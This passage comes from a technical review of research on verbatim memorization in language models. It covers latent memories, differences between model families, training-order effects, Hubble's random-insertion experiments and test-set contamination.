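This result follows partly from the definition of "guess", which depends on overlap between prompt and continuation. Overlapping text produces diagonal stripes in the attention weights whether or not the model memorized anything. The number of copies in the training data leaves no such visible trace in the text, so the networks could detect repetition within a text much more easily than duplication across documents. Dentan and colleagues overstate their findings when they say their experiments demonstrate that duplication is necessary for verbatim memorization. Their suspicion about recollected text is still reasonable, since much of it may have near-copies that an exact count misses. The printed examples include Bible verses and standard legal language.

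### Memorized text that resurfaces

Half of the early sequences that the finished 12B model could reproduce were not extractable at the first checkpoint tested, although the model had already trained on them. The model probably memorized some of these from copies that appeared later in training. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern in text that a model had seen only once.

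They used the deduplicated 1B Pythia model and Amber-7B. They chose sequences from early in training that were complex, meaning that a compression program could not shrink them below 80% of their original size. At checkpoints from step 10,000 to step 43,000, they prompted the Pythia model with 32 tokens and counted the edits needed to turn the next 64 tokens it generated into the true text. All of these checkpoints come before the second epoch, so a second pass over the data cannot explain any change.

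The number of edits rose and fell for individual sequences, but the average showed no clear trend. Some sequences that needed more than 50 edits at step 10,000 needed fewer than ten at some point in the next 10,000 steps. Duan and colleagues call these latent memories. They made 200 copies of the model, added slight random noise to the weights of each, and kept the best output for every sequence. This method recovered the latent sequences at step 10,000, before they had resurfaced. It did not recover sequences that stayed unmemorized or that the model had yet to train on. Taking 200 random samples from the unaltered model did not recover the latent sequences.

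A simpler explanation is that the latent sequences were already near the threshold. The researchers found that the model assigned them much higher probabilities than it gave other sequences. If the model fails to reproduce a sequence only because it gets one early token wrong, a slight change in the weights can correct that token and let the model produce the rest. Random noise would make this correction about as well as further training. This explanation would also fit a gradient analysis, described in a later section, in which memorized sequences separate from the others early in training.

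This suggests that an engineer could improve the forecasts by flagging every sensitive text to which the trial model gives an unusually high probability. The recall figures above count only exact reproduction, so some of the misses may have been texts that the trial model nearly reproduced, which their probabilities would have revealed. Duan and colleagues recommend this kind of test for latent memories. Precision would fall, but that is acceptable here.

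The evidence that one exposure is enough is weaker. Duan and colleagues also ran a check that removed sequences sharing a run of at least 30 tokens with other training text, but this misses altered copies. One of their examples is an automatic notice in Spanish from an Ubuntu chat channel. By step 15,000, the model's output had switched to a different wording of the notice, which included a command for joining the Spanish channel that wasn't in the original. The model had presumably trained on other versions of the notice.

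### Other model families

Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, ran the usual 32-token test on 20 models from six families: Pythia, the three generations of OLMo, OpenLLaMA, and StarCoder, which was trained only on code. They sampled 300,000 sequences from each source in each family's training data.

Larger models memorize more in every family, and the rate rises in a nearly straight line on a logarithmic plot. But rates differ between families by up to a factor of 100. StarCoder reproduced nearly 10% of the sampled sequences, while the smallest OLMo 1 model reproduced about 0.1%. Size made a much smaller difference within OLMo 2, where the 32B model reproduced about 2.5 times as many sequences as the 1B model. A developer could extrapolate a memorization rate from small to large models within one family but should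 not apply the result to another family.

Chen and colleagues suggest that training set size and training method explain some of the differences. The comparison cannot confirm this, because the families also differ in their sources, their amount of duplication and how they split text into tokens. The sampling also affects the rates, since every source counts equally regardless of size. OLMo 3's data have separate sources for 15 programming languages, which gives code a large weight. In OLMo 2's 13B model, a quarter of the memorized sequences come from FLAN, a collection of instruction-following exercises that reuses a limited set of templates.

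Free text, meaning ordinary prose, makes up a greater share of what larger models memorize. In Pythia it rises from 5.5% at 1B to 8.6% at 12B, and in OpenLLaMA from 21.9% at 3B to 28.1% at 13B. This agrees with the growth of recollected text in Pythia. The percentages are not comparable between families because Chen and colleagues classify text inconsistently. They define code and mathematics as structural text, but they count Pythia's arXiv papers and mathematics problems as free text and its Enron emails as structural.

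### Simple text and repeated text

In all of these studies, the researchers observed already trained models, and nobody had controlled how many copies of each text were in the training data. Simple texts also tend to be common. A software licence is formulaic and appears in thousands of places, so a model may reproduce it for either reason.

Statistical adjustment helps to some extent. In the standard Pile, Duan and colleagues found that texts with more copies were easier to memorize than others of similar complexity, and that simpler texts were easier to memorize than others with a similar number of copies. Both factors seem to matter, but the measurements are imperfect. For example, an alphabetical list of the American states does not compress especially well, yet almost any model can complete it. The list also appears on many web pages with small differences in punctuation, and an exact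 count would treat these versions as different texts.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) accounts for predictability more directly, by comparing training text with control text from outside the training data. The researchers measure how likely OLMo 2 is to generate the true continuation of each Wikipedia passage. They set a threshold that only about 0.08% of nearly 5,000 control sequences would pass, and subtract this rate from the rate for training sequences. The difference is larger for continuations of 50 tokens than for continuations of 10, probably because long continuations are harder to predict without memorization.

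Comparing training texts with control texts removes lucky guesses from the total if the two sets are equally predictable, but it does not show how many exposures the model needed. OLMo 2 may reproduce a Wikipedia passage because it trained on dozens of copies from other websites, and the comparison cannot distinguish that from memorization after a single exposure.

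## Whether the time at which a text is seen matters

The forecasts in the last section do not account for when in training a model sees a text. A Pythia model goes through about 141,000 more updates after seeing a text at step 2,000, but only 1,000 after seeing one at step 142,000. Biderman and colleagues expected models to memorize later text more often, but after testing this in the 2023 Pythia paper they concluded that order has little effect. Later studies with more sensitive measures did find an effect, though it is small for an average text.

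### The Poisson test

The hypothesis came from an intuition, shared by several of the researchers, that a language model adds new information to an internal representation and then reworks the whole. A text seen late in training would have had less time to blend in, so the model would be more likely to reproduce it exactly. If that were right, a developer could reduce memorization of sensitive text just by reordering the training data.

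The researchers ran the usual extraction test on the training sequences of both 12B models. They divided the sequences, in training order, into batches of 512 and counted the memorized ones in each. If memorized sequences occur independently and at a constant rate, these counts follow a Poisson distribution, so the probability that a batch contains k of them is λ^k e^(−λ) / k!, where λ is the average number per batch. The researchers compared the observed counts with the best-fitting Poisson distribution on a quantile-quantile plot, which plots the percentiles of one distribution against those of the other. The fit was extremely good, which they took as evidence that the rate was constant.

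However, a good fit on such a plot is weak evidence of a constant rate. The standard 12B model memorized 1.62% of its sequences, or 8.3 per batch of 512. The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, so a constant rate gives a variance of 8.3. Now suppose the rate rose steadily from 6.6 at the start of training to 10 at the end, an increase of about 50%. This adds (10 − 6.6)² / 12 = 0.96 to the variance, or 12%, and the percentiles hardly move:

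| Percentile of batches | Memorized sequences, constant rate | Memorized sequences, rising rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 2 |
| 10th | 5 | 5 |
| 50th | 8 | 8 |
| 90th | 12 | 12 |
| 95th | 13 | 14 |
| 99th | 16 | 16 |

The plot would also look the same if the batches were shuffled, so it can't show whether their order matters. A direct test would compare the average count in the first and last tenths of training. With about 286,000 batches in all, each average would have a standard error of about 0.02, and the rise in this example would produce a gap of about 3.

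Duplicates make an effect of order even harder to see. About 84% of the sequences that the deduplicated 12B model can reproduce are recited text. Copies of such a text are scattered through training, so the position of one copy doesn't reliably show when the model last trained on the text. Only 13% of the reproducible sequences are recollected text. If the rate of recollected text rose by half over training while everything else stayed flat, the total number of reproducible sequences per batch would rise by only about 5%, and the variance by about 0.2%.

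### Estimating memorization from a single run

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, measured counterfactual memorization instead. They define it with potential outcomes, a framework from statistics in which every subject has one outcome for each treatment it might receive, although nobody can observe more than one of them. Here the subject is a training sequence x and the treatment is training on it at step g. The outcome Y(x, c, g) is how well the checkpoint from step c predicts the sequence. Writing g = ∞ for a sequence that the model never trains on, they define memorization as

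memorization of x at step c = Y(x, c, g) − Y(x, c, ∞).

They measure prediction mainly by log-likelihood, the sum of the log probabilities the model assigns to the sequence's tokens. It is negative, and values closer to zero mean better prediction.

Anyone can compute the first term from a released checkpoint, but the second is missing, and other methods handle this differently. Zhang and colleagues, in their C4 study, averaged over many runs with and without each text. The average describes what a kind of model tends to memorize but hides the effect of order in any particular run. An extraction test in effect treats the second term as zero, which is wrong for predictable text such as a list of whole numbers.

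Lesci and colleagues estimate the missing term from validation text, which comes from the same collection but which the model never trained on. They do this for groups of sequences, because no single validation text is a reliable stand-in for a single training text. Let A(g, c) be the average log-likelihood, at checkpoint c, of the sequences trained on at step g, and let A(∞, c) be the average for validation text. The simplest estimator is

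difference = A(g, c) − A(∞, c).

It is correct if the training and validation texts are random draws from the same source. But EleutherAI removed near-duplicates from the deduplicated models' training data and not from the validation data, so one set may be easier to predict than the other.

The researchers therefore used difference-in-differences, a method that economists use to estimate the effect of a policy that some regions adopt and others don't. It compares changes over time:

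effect = [A(g, c) − A(g, g−1)] − [A(∞, c) − A(∞, g−1)].

An example with invented log-likelihoods shows why this helps:

| | Just before step g | At checkpoint c | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch trained on at step g | −5,300 | −5,200 | +100 |
| Untrained text | −5,500 | −5,420 | +80 |

Of the batch's gain of 100, 80 comes from the model's improvement at text of all kinds and 20 from training on the batch. The simple difference at checkpoint c would have been 220, but 200 of that was there before the model trained on the batch. An effect of 20 makes a whole 2,048-token sequence about 485 million times as probable, but it raises the typical token's probability by only about 1%, so few greedy predictions would change.

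One of the estimate's two assumptions is "parallel trends", which means that the batch's average would have changed by as much as the untrained text's if the model had not trained on the batch. This could fail if, for example, the batch held more computer code than the untrained text and the model was improving faster at code than at prose. Researchers can partly check the assumption by comparing the two groups before step g, when the model has trained on neither.

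The "no anticipation" assumption is that training on a batch has no effect before it happens. But an earlier copy of the same text would already have raised the "before" score, making the estimated effect too small. A later copy would raise the batch's score after step g, which would look like lasting memory of the original exposure. Lesci and colleagues therefore chose the deduplicated models and focused on the first epoch. Near-copies that survived deduplication can still distort the estimates, though less than the duplicates in the standard data would have.

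Difference-in-differences is also more precise than the simple difference, provided a text's score at one checkpoint predicts its score at another reasonably well. Some texts are far harder to predict than others, and comparing each text with itself removes most of that variation. If the scores before and after have correlation ρ, the variance of the estimate is 2(1 − ρ) times that of the simple difference. A correlation of 0.99 therefore reduces the variance by 98%.

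### Memorization profiles

Pythia's regular checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so Lesci and colleagues treated all the sequences between two checkpoints as one group. They randomly drew ten batches from each group and ten sequences from each batch, for 100 sequences per group and about 14,300 over the full run. They also added 2,000 validation sequences. The main analysis has 96 time points, from step 0 to step 95,000, and covers six model sizes. They left out the 2.8B model because its checkpoints did not seem to match the published data order.

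The result for each model is a grid, called a memorization profile, with a row for each training group and a column for each checkpoint. In the first epoch, 4,560 cells are for checkpoints at or after the group's exposure. Testing each cell separately at the usual 5% level would produce over 200 false findings if there were no memorization, so the researchers used confidence intervals that hold for all the cells at once.

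Right after exposure, memorization is strongest for text seen early in training, and it declines in step with the learning rate. The sequences in a group can fall anywhere within 1,000 steps, so even this immediate effect includes some forgetting. The effect then fades and levels off after about 25,000 more steps. Larger models retain more, and the 70M model has no detectable memorization beyond the immediate effect. At the end of the first epoch, many groups show no significant effect, and the most recently seen groups show the largest. The 410M model's profile predicts the 12B model's well. The profiles of the 70M and 160M models predict it less well, perhaps because both models were unstable in training.

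*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (2025) reports a similar pattern in which email addresses become extractable as a model trains. Immediate memorization was more common early in training, and the models forgot addresses throughout. Many addresses became extractable only some time after the model had trained on them. Some forgotten addresses became extractable again when later training text shared short runs of tokens with them.

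### The learning rate

Lesci and colleagues suggest that the learning rate explains both ends of the profile. When the rate is high, each update changes the weights a lot, so the model learns more from the current batch but also overwrites more of what it learned from earlier ones. When the rate is low, the model learns less from new text but also overwrites less of what it learned before, so more of what it learns late remains at the end of training.

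Pythia is not a proper test of this, because the learning rate followed much the same curve in every run, so its effect cannot be separated from that of the training step. Even under a constant learning rate, the most recent text would have an advantage because fewer updates had followed it. The first epoch also doesn't show what happens at very low learning rates, since the rate was still about a third of its peak at step 95,000.

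Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, varied the learning rate and other settings in models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters. After each run, they measured how well the final model predicted every training batch and plotted the result against the batch's position in training. In one experiment, the learning rate fell to 1% of its peak after 70% of training, and the final model predicted text seen just before the drop better than text seen after it. When the rate fell linearly to zero, the final model best predicted text seen slightly before the end of training.

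Their explanation starts from AdamW, the standard algorithm for updating a language model's weights. At each step it shrinks the weights slightly and adds an update in proportion to the learning rate. The final weights are therefore a weighted sum of all the updates, in which the update from step i has the coefficient

c(i) = η(i) λ × [1 − η(i+1) λ] × … × [1 − η(T) λ],

where η is the learning rate, λ sets the amount of shrinking and T is the last step. A text that arrives when the learning rate is near zero has a tiny coefficient, however recent it is. Shrinking reduces the coefficients of early updates, but models retain early text even less well than the coefficients suggest. The researchers' explanation is that as the rest of the network changes, an old update no longer helps with the text it came from. They model this by multiplying the square root of c(i) by t^m, where t is the fraction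 of training completed at step i and m is a fitted number. The resulting curves have a correlation of about 0.98 with the observed ones.

They apply the idea to Llama 3, Meta's 2024 model family. Meta ended training with a set of school mathematics problems, which improved the 8B model's score on a test of similar problems but not the 405B model's. The larger model received only about three updates in this last phase, at a learning rate close to zero, so it could retain almost nothing from it.

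These results support the part of the hypothesis about high learning rates. They also show that the text a model retains best need not be the last text it saw, which could not have been seen in the Pythia profiles. However, the results concern average prediction quality on ordinary text, and Bergsma and colleagues tested placement with useful material such as code, so it is less certain that rare sensitive passages follow the same curve.

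### Detecting training order in a finished model

If a model predicts recent text slightly better, the order of its training data should be detectable from its outputs. Kuditipudi and colleagues used this to build a test of whether someone else's model derives from a developer's own. They call the effect palimpsestic memorization, after the reused parchments on which traces of older writing remain. The test has four steps:

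1. The developer samples sequences from the training data and notes the step at which the model trained on each.
2. They compute the log-likelihood that the suspect model gives to each sequence.
3. They subtract the log-likelihood from a reference model that did not train in that order, since some texts are easier than others for any model.
4. They calculate the rank correlation between these differences and the training steps, and from it a p-value, the probability of a correlation at least as strong if the suspect model were unrelated to the training run.

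The test needs neither validation text nor an assumption about trends. Developers normally shuffle their data, so each text's position is random, as in a randomized experiment. For an unrelated model, any correlation is due to chance.

The choice of reference model matters a great deal. These are p-values for the deduplicated 6.9B model when tested on 20 million tokens:

| Reference model | p-value |
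|---|---|
| None | 0.21 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.008 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.001 |
| Pythia 1B | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Pythia 6.9B (the standard twin) | 8 × 10⁻²⁰ |

The standard twin works best as the reference model because it predicts the same kinds of text about equally well but was trained on them in a different order. Without a reference model, the test detects nothing in the same 20 million tokens.

The correlations are typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so they are detectable only in large samples. The test statistic is roughly the correlation times the square root of the number of sequences. A correlation of 0.005 gives a statistic of 0.5 with 10,000 sequences, which is indistinguishable from chance. With a million sequences, the statistic is 5 and the p-value is about 3 × 10⁻⁷. A p-value this small is strong evidence that order had an effect, but it doesn't mean the effect was large.

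Kuditipudi and colleagues could still detect the order of the first 70,000 training steps in the deduplicated 6.9B model at step 140,000, with a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁶⁶ using 40,000 sequences. The effect was weaker in smaller models, which agrees with the memorization profiles. It usually survived fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a base model to a task. The test gave p-values of around 10⁻⁸ or less for all but six of the more than 40 fine-tuned Pythia and OLMo models.

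The test also nearly settles the doubt about the deduplicated 2.8B model. The published model was almost certainly trained on the standard Pile, since its p-value is 10⁻⁶⁰ for the order of the standard data and 0.91 for the order of the deduplicated data. The older v0 release of the same model shows the opposite pattern, as expected.

The task is harder for a developer who has only text from the suspect model and cannot query it. One method counts how many short phrases the text shares with each training batch, but it needs several hundred thousand tokens to give consistent results, even when the text comes directly from the original model. Another method repeats the end of training several times with the data reshuffled, then checks whether the original model assigns the text a higher probability than the retrained copies do. This worked with 320 tokens in very small models.

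A model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, may also reflect the order of its training data. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a model in six stages on different data and recovered the order of the stages from its activations. Training the model again on one stage's data suggested that the activations reflect the most recent exposure rather than the first. But the order remained readable after further training on a mixture of all six datasets, which is hard to explain by recency alone.

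### Why the studies disagree

Lesci and colleagues attribute their disagreement with the Pythia paper to differences in measures and statistical methods, and their results support this. When they replaced log-likelihood with token accuracy, the share of tokens that a model ranks first, most of the immediate effect in the 410M model disappeared. Exact extraction is even coarser, since it requires 32 correct tokens in a row.

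Sample size explains another apparent conflict. Lesci and colleagues found no significant memorization at the end of the first epoch for many groups of sequences, while Kuditipudi and colleagues found traces of training order that had lasted for 70,000 steps. Each group had only 100 sequences, whereas Kuditipudi and colleagues tested for a single trend across 40,000. The model may therefore have retained a little from the groups without a significant result.

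There is also some evidence that order affects extraction itself. *Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training* reports that text from the final cooldown phase, when the learning rate falls, was much easier to extract than earlier text, even though the model saw it fewer times. However, developers often choose different data for this phase, and that data may be easier to memorize. *Hubble* (2025), discussed in the next section, avoids this problem by controlling when text enters training, and also finds that models memorize late text more than early text.

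Biderman and colleagues accept in their 2026 position paper that later work confirmed the original hypothesis. This seems right for likelihoods, but the size of the effect on exact reproduction by Pythia is still unknown. It is probably modest because most of the text these models reproduce has many copies. Comparing extraction rates at the beginning and end of training, separately for rare and duplicated text, would give an estimate, and the extraction results needed already exist.

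### Where to put sensitive text

Researchers give different advice about when in a run a developer should train on sensitive text that can't be left out. Biderman and colleagues recommend putting it first, but only so that the developer can check for memorization early in the run. Lesci and colleagues also favour early batches, because memorization fades. Leybzon and Kervadec (2024), in *Learning, Forgetting, Remembering*, tentatively recommend the middle of training. The curves from Bergsma and colleagues suggest a third option, the last few steps of a run whose learning rate falls to zero. Few texts would fit there, however, and the choice would be risky because no later training would overwrite whatever the model did learn.

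Early placement has the most support, but the benefit may be small. In the forecasting study, the finished 12B model could still reproduce over 91% of the sequences it could reproduce after 16% of training. Much of that text probably recurred later in the data, so a unique customer record might fade more. A developer would have to move every copy to the start, including altered copies that a deduplication search misses. If the developer also releases checkpoints, as EleutherAI did, early placement puts the sensitive text where immediate memorization is strongest, and anyone can download the model saved just after that point.

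## Experiments that insert text at random

In ordinary training data, texts with many copies also tend to be simple, which makes it hard to measure the effect of an extra exposure. Hubble's developers avoided this problem by choosing a set of texts and randomly assigning how many copies of each to include in the training data.

### Why random assignment helps

If a model reproduces more of the texts that occur 16 times in its data than of those that occur once, the gap between the groups has two parts:

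observed difference = effect of the extra copies + difference that would exist without them.

Statistical adjustment can only reduce the second part. Random assignment makes it zero on average, whatever makes some texts easier than others. If a computer randomly assigns no copies to 1,000 book passages and 16 copies to another 1,000, both groups will have about the same mix of easy and hard passages.

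Deduplication differs from random insertion because it affects texts that were already repeated on the web, and those texts are not typical. In Pythia, deduplication also changed much else about the training data. Hubble's developers changed 0.08% of the tokens in the smaller of their two training sets and left the rest nearly as it was. They can also compare texts with 0 and 16 copies within a single model. Both groups of texts belong to the same training run, with one seed and one learning-rate schedule, so variation between runs cannot explain a difference between them.

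### Hubble's design

The core release in *Hubble* has eight models, one for each combination of size (1B or 8B parameters), training length (100 or 500 billion tokens) and data (standard or "perturbed", meaning with inserted text). They use the architecture of Meta's Llama 3 and train on DCLM, a filtered and already deduplicated collection of web pages. The 100-billion-token dataset is the first part of the larger one. The inserted texts represent three kinds of risk:

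| Risk | Inserted texts |
|---|---|
| Copyright | 1,000-character passages from popular and little-read Project Gutenberg books and from recent Wikipedia articles; one sentence from each of many pairs of paraphrases |
| Privacy | Invented biographies; the openings of European Court of Human Rights cases; chats between people with random usernames |
| Test contamination | Benchmark questions with their answers, including trivia (PopQA), exam questions (MMLU) and everyday reasoning (HellaSwag, PIQA, WinoGrande) |

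Each text was randomly assigned 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies, although some of these levels were not used in the smaller collections. For every text with 256 copies, there were about 28 with none, 10 with 1 copy, 10 with 4, 5 with 16 and 2 with 64. The high-copy groups could be small because models' predictions vary little on heavily repeated texts.

The insertion program works as follows:

1. It picks a 2,048-token sequence from the standard model's training data.
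2. It picks a gap between two documents in that sequence.
3. It puts the new text in the gap, with an end-of-document marker on each side.
4. It trims the sequence back to 2,048 tokens without cutting the new text.

No sequence receives more than one insertion. The copies total 79.9 million tokens in 818,000 sequences, or about 98 tokens each. About 17 sequences in every batch of 1,024 are altered in the 100-billion-token run, and about three in the 500-billion-token run, where the same copies make up 0.016% of the data. The insertions have little effect on the models' general abilities. On seven benchmarks, the 1B twins score within two percentage points of each other, except on the small and noisy WSC test.

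A copy count is only meaningful if the web pages do not already contain the text. The developers searched the pages for long exact overlaps with the inserted texts and deleted 7,540 documents, less than 0.002% of the total. When a short text such as a test question overlapped with a web page, they dropped the text and kept the page. An exact search misses altered copies, so some passages counted as having no copies may have had a few. Because passages were assigned to groups at random, these missed copies should not favour any group, but they may make the difference between zero copies and one harder to detect.

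### Dilution and model size

In *Hubble*, the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less on nearly every test than the one trained on 100 billion, when both saw the same number of copies of a text. *Hubble* calls this dilution. A text with 256 copies recurs about every 190 steps in the 100-billion-token run and every 930 steps in the 500-billion-token run, so the model in the longer run has more time to forget it between exposures.

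Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) had already shown dilution for test questions in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* They inserted benchmark questions at random positions in the training data and compared the model's accuracy on these with its accuracy on held-out questions. DeepMind's Chinchilla study had found that about 20 training tokens per parameter makes the best use of compute. At twice that ratio, a 124M-parameter model trained with 12 copies of each inserted question was 18 percentage points more accurate on those questions than on the held-out ones. At 15 times the ratio, the difference was no longer distinguishable from zero.

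Hubble's developers go further and conclude that the risk depends on how frequent a text is relative to the size of the training data. If only this relative frequency matters, 16 copies in the smaller dataset should have the same effect as 80 in the larger. The published models allow only a rough check, because the closest group in the larger dataset has 64 copies rather than 80, and the longer training run also produces a better language model and lowers the learning rate more slowly.

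The 8B models memorized more than the 1B models at the same number of copies. For passages from little-read books inserted 16 times, the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens predicted an inserted passage better than a never-inserted one in 73% of random pairs. The 1B model did so in 55% of pairs, where chance is 50%. Among three 1B models with 8, 16 and 32 layers, the deepest memorized slightly more than the others.

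### The timing runs

Hubble's developers trained six more 1B models, each with all the copies inserted in a different half or quarter of a 100-billion-token run. The model that received them in the first quarter no longer showed memorization at the end of training. The one that received them in the last quarter memorized more than the ordinary perturbed model, whose copies were spread over the whole run. Across checkpoints, memorization of texts with 256 copies rose while the copies were being inserted, peaked when they stopped and then declined.

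This is cleaner evidence than Pythia's data order can provide, since no exact copies arrive after the chosen period. Comparing the four quarters changes only the timing, because the copies are equally dense in each. The comparison with the ordinary perturbed model is less clean, because squeezing the copies into a quarter of the run makes them four times as dense, which may add to the effect of being recent. Nobody has yet explained why Bordt and colleagues found the opposite in their much smaller models, which overfitted most to questions spread throughout training, even compared with those seen near the end.

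### Personal details and book passages

The invented biographies follow a template with a person's name, nationality, birthplace, university, birth date, email address, occupation and a random 32-character identifier. The developers gave a model part of a biography and asked it either to pick a missing detail from a list or to generate it. When the prompt included most of the biography, the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens recovered missing details nearly 100% of the time if its training data contained 16 copies of that biography. It recovered them much less often when the prompt gave only the person's name.

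Whether the model produced the random identifier depended heavily on the prompt. It could generate the identifier after the full preceding text, so it had clearly memorized it, but when given only the name, it produced a generic sentence. Email addresses were easier to recover from any prompt. In the paper's sample biography, the address is the first name at gmail.com, so guessing may explain part of this. Even standard models can often guess a nationality from a name. The biographies that were never inserted show how often such guesses succeed, which is an advantage over testing on real data.

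The chats tested whether a model could connect a username with facts about the person that were not stated in the training text. For each chat, the developers had a separate description of the speaker, such as a dancer who dislikes country music. Given this description, models picked the right username out of ten at most 34% of the time, for chats with 64 copies. Given the username, they did little better than chance at picking the description.

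Rewording the biographies did not protect them. The developers trained more models on biographies with each copy worded differently. When given every other detail, the 8B model picked the missing one 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the model trained on exact copies. But it did better than that model when the prompt contained only the name. Varied wording seems to make a fact easier to recall from a short question, so paraphrasing may be a poor way to hide private facts.

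For book and encyclopedia passages, the number of copies needed to detect an effect depended on the measure, as it did in the studies of data order. The 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens assigned significantly higher likelihood to Wikipedia passages with four copies than to those with none. When the test was exact reproduction of the next 100 tokens from a 50-token prompt, a difference appeared only at 16 copies. The 1B models showed no difference between popular books and others, and the 8B models showed only a slight one, although the developers had expected popular books to be easier to memorize because other web pages discuss them.

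### Test questions

For the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of a test question was enough to raise accuracy on that question in PopQA, HellaSwag and PIQA. Accuracy on other questions from the same tests mostly did not improve. It rose slightly on PopQA and some versions of HellaSwag, and fell on WinoGrande.

The WinoGrande results show how memorizing one answer can hurt accuracy on a similar question. The benchmark's questions come in pairs that differ in a word or two, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the ___ is too large" and the same sentence ending in "small". The developers inserted only one question from each pair. The perturbed models did worse on the other question than on questions from pairs they had never trained on. A model that has memorized "the trophy" as the answer to the first sentence is likely to give it for the second as well.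 The models also failed to transfer answers between formats. When they trained on a question in multiple-choice form and were tested on filling in the blank, more copies could even lower accuracy.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, found similarly narrow learning on MATH, a set of competition problems that require written solutions. They trained separate models on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the whole test set, at sizes from 34M to 344M parameters. At about 100 copies, scores on the original problems jumped to near the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, accuracy never exceeded 0.04%. These models were too small to solve such problems by reasoning, so the result shows only that their memory was tied to the original wording. Larger models might learn more from the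 same solutions.

Training a separate model for each dose prevents texts with many copies from affecting those with few. But it takes more compute per dose, which is why these models are so small. High doses also change the training data as a whole. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so 316 copies come to some 440 million, while the smallest model trained on only 680 million in total. In Hubble, all the doses share one run and make up a tiny part of its training data.

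### Whether inserted texts affect each other

Comparing texts with 0 and 16 copies in the same training run assumes that training on one text does not change how well the model predicts another. Hubble tested this by training three 1B models, each with only one kind of inserted text (copyright, privacy or test-set). Each model matched the ordinary perturbed model on its own kind of text, so interference between the three kinds was small.

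This check cannot detect interference between inserted texts of the same kind, which occurred with ELLie, a small test about sentences with omitted words. Many ELLie questions share a first sentence, and the random draw put some of these in the zero-copy group and others in groups with many copies. Standard models scored near 0% on ELLie, while perturbed models scored above 50% on questions they had never trained on. The developers therefore ruled ELLie out for studying dilution. Bordt and colleagues found near-duplicate questions in all the benchmarks they used and filtered them before assigning copies.

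The biographies have a milder version of the same problem. Perturbed models assign a higher likelihood than standard models do even to biographies that were never inserted, because the perturbed models have learned the template. The difference between perturbed and standard models therefore includes knowledge of the template. Comparing inserted and never-inserted biographies within the perturbed model measures memory of the individual person more directly.

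### Adding text to a partly trained Pythia

Researchers can insert text without training a model from scratch. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, continued training from checkpoints of deduplicated Pythia models. From each checkpoint they trained two models, one on the Pile alone and one on the Pile with new sequences inserted at regular intervals. The sequences came from web pages published after the Pile's cutoff date, and the researchers checked that none shared more than 50 characters with the Pile. They also used versions with the tokens shuffled to see how much ordinary language structure helps memorization.

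To test a single exposure, the researchers put a sequence in the first batch after step 80,000 and trained for 200 steps. They prompted the model with different parts of the sequence and recorded the longest exact continuation. With a batch of 128, the 6.9B model's best average was 12 tokens, with a spread of 3.7, and about five tokens for shuffled sequences. Memorization decreased as the batch size grew, and Pythia's real batches are eight times larger. The researchers also used shorter sequences and about twice Pythia's learning rate at that point, both of which should make memorization easier. A Pythia model of this size therefore seems very unlikely to memorize an arbitrary 32-token passage exactly from one exposure.

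Some memorized sequences seem to occur only once in the Pile. Huang and colleagues examined these rare cases by hand and classed 54% as templates, 21% as variants of other texts, 17% as repeating or counting patterns and 8% as combinations of common phrases. In some cases, a checkpoint from before the model had trained on the sequence could already produce it or something close to it.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that their results may contradict this, because even one copy of the MATH test set lowered a model's prediction error on it below the limit they had estimated for clean data. But a lower prediction error does not mean that the model can reproduce the text exactly. One copy of the test set also contains 5,000 problems in the same format, so a model can learn the format of any one problem from the other 4,999.

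In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues inserted sequences repeatedly, starting from checkpoints at steps 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 and using the same learning rate each time. Models that started from later checkpoints memorized longer passages. Pythia's memorization profiles showed the opposite trend for immediate effects, probably because the learning rate was falling during Pythia's training.

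The untouched copy also shows what a model would have predicted without the inserted text. In one experiment with the 160M model, the copy correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens in the memorized sequences. The researchers then replaced parts of the model's internal activity for the prompt with activity from unrelated text. This did not change the model's predictions for some later tokens, which suggests that the model stores only part of a passage and fills in the rest from its general knowledge of language.

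The inserted sequences recurred much more often than those in Hubble, about every 2.6 or 13 million tokens, compared with about every 390 million for Hubble's most frequent texts in the shorter runs. The doubt about the 2.8B model's training data should matter little here, since the inserted sequences were new to both versions of the Pile. Future studies of this kind could start from Hubble instead, because Allegro Lab, the group behind it, has released the optimizer states (the running averages of recent updates that the training algorithm keeps). Huang and colleagues had to approximate these with extra training.

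### Left-to-right and fill-in-the-middle twins

Controlled copies can also show whether a training method changes memorization. Von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, trained two 3B models on about 103 billion tokens each. One was trained on text in its normal order, and the other on text in which many documents had been cut at two random points and the middle part moved to the end. This method, common for coding assistants, teaches a model to fill a gap using the text on both sides.

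The researchers took 33,720 excerpts of 4,096 tokens from Gutenberg books and divided them into 12 groups, whose excerpts appeared 1 to 128 times in training. They balanced the groups so that a model trained only on web text predicted them equally well on average. After training, they gave both models 100 tokens from an excerpt and calculated the probability that each would produce the next 32 exactly. They counted a passage as extractable if this probability was at least 0.1%, which is a looser test than the greedy one used for Pythia.

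Of about 337,000 passages tested, 3,279 were extractable from the left-to-right model and 2,230 from the fill-in-the-middle model. At 128 exposures, however, the fill-in-the-middle model had more extractable passages. Extraction from the left-to-right model levelled off as exposures grew, while extraction from the fill-in-the-middle model rose steadily. The fill-in-the-middle model also recovered slightly more partly correct text overall.

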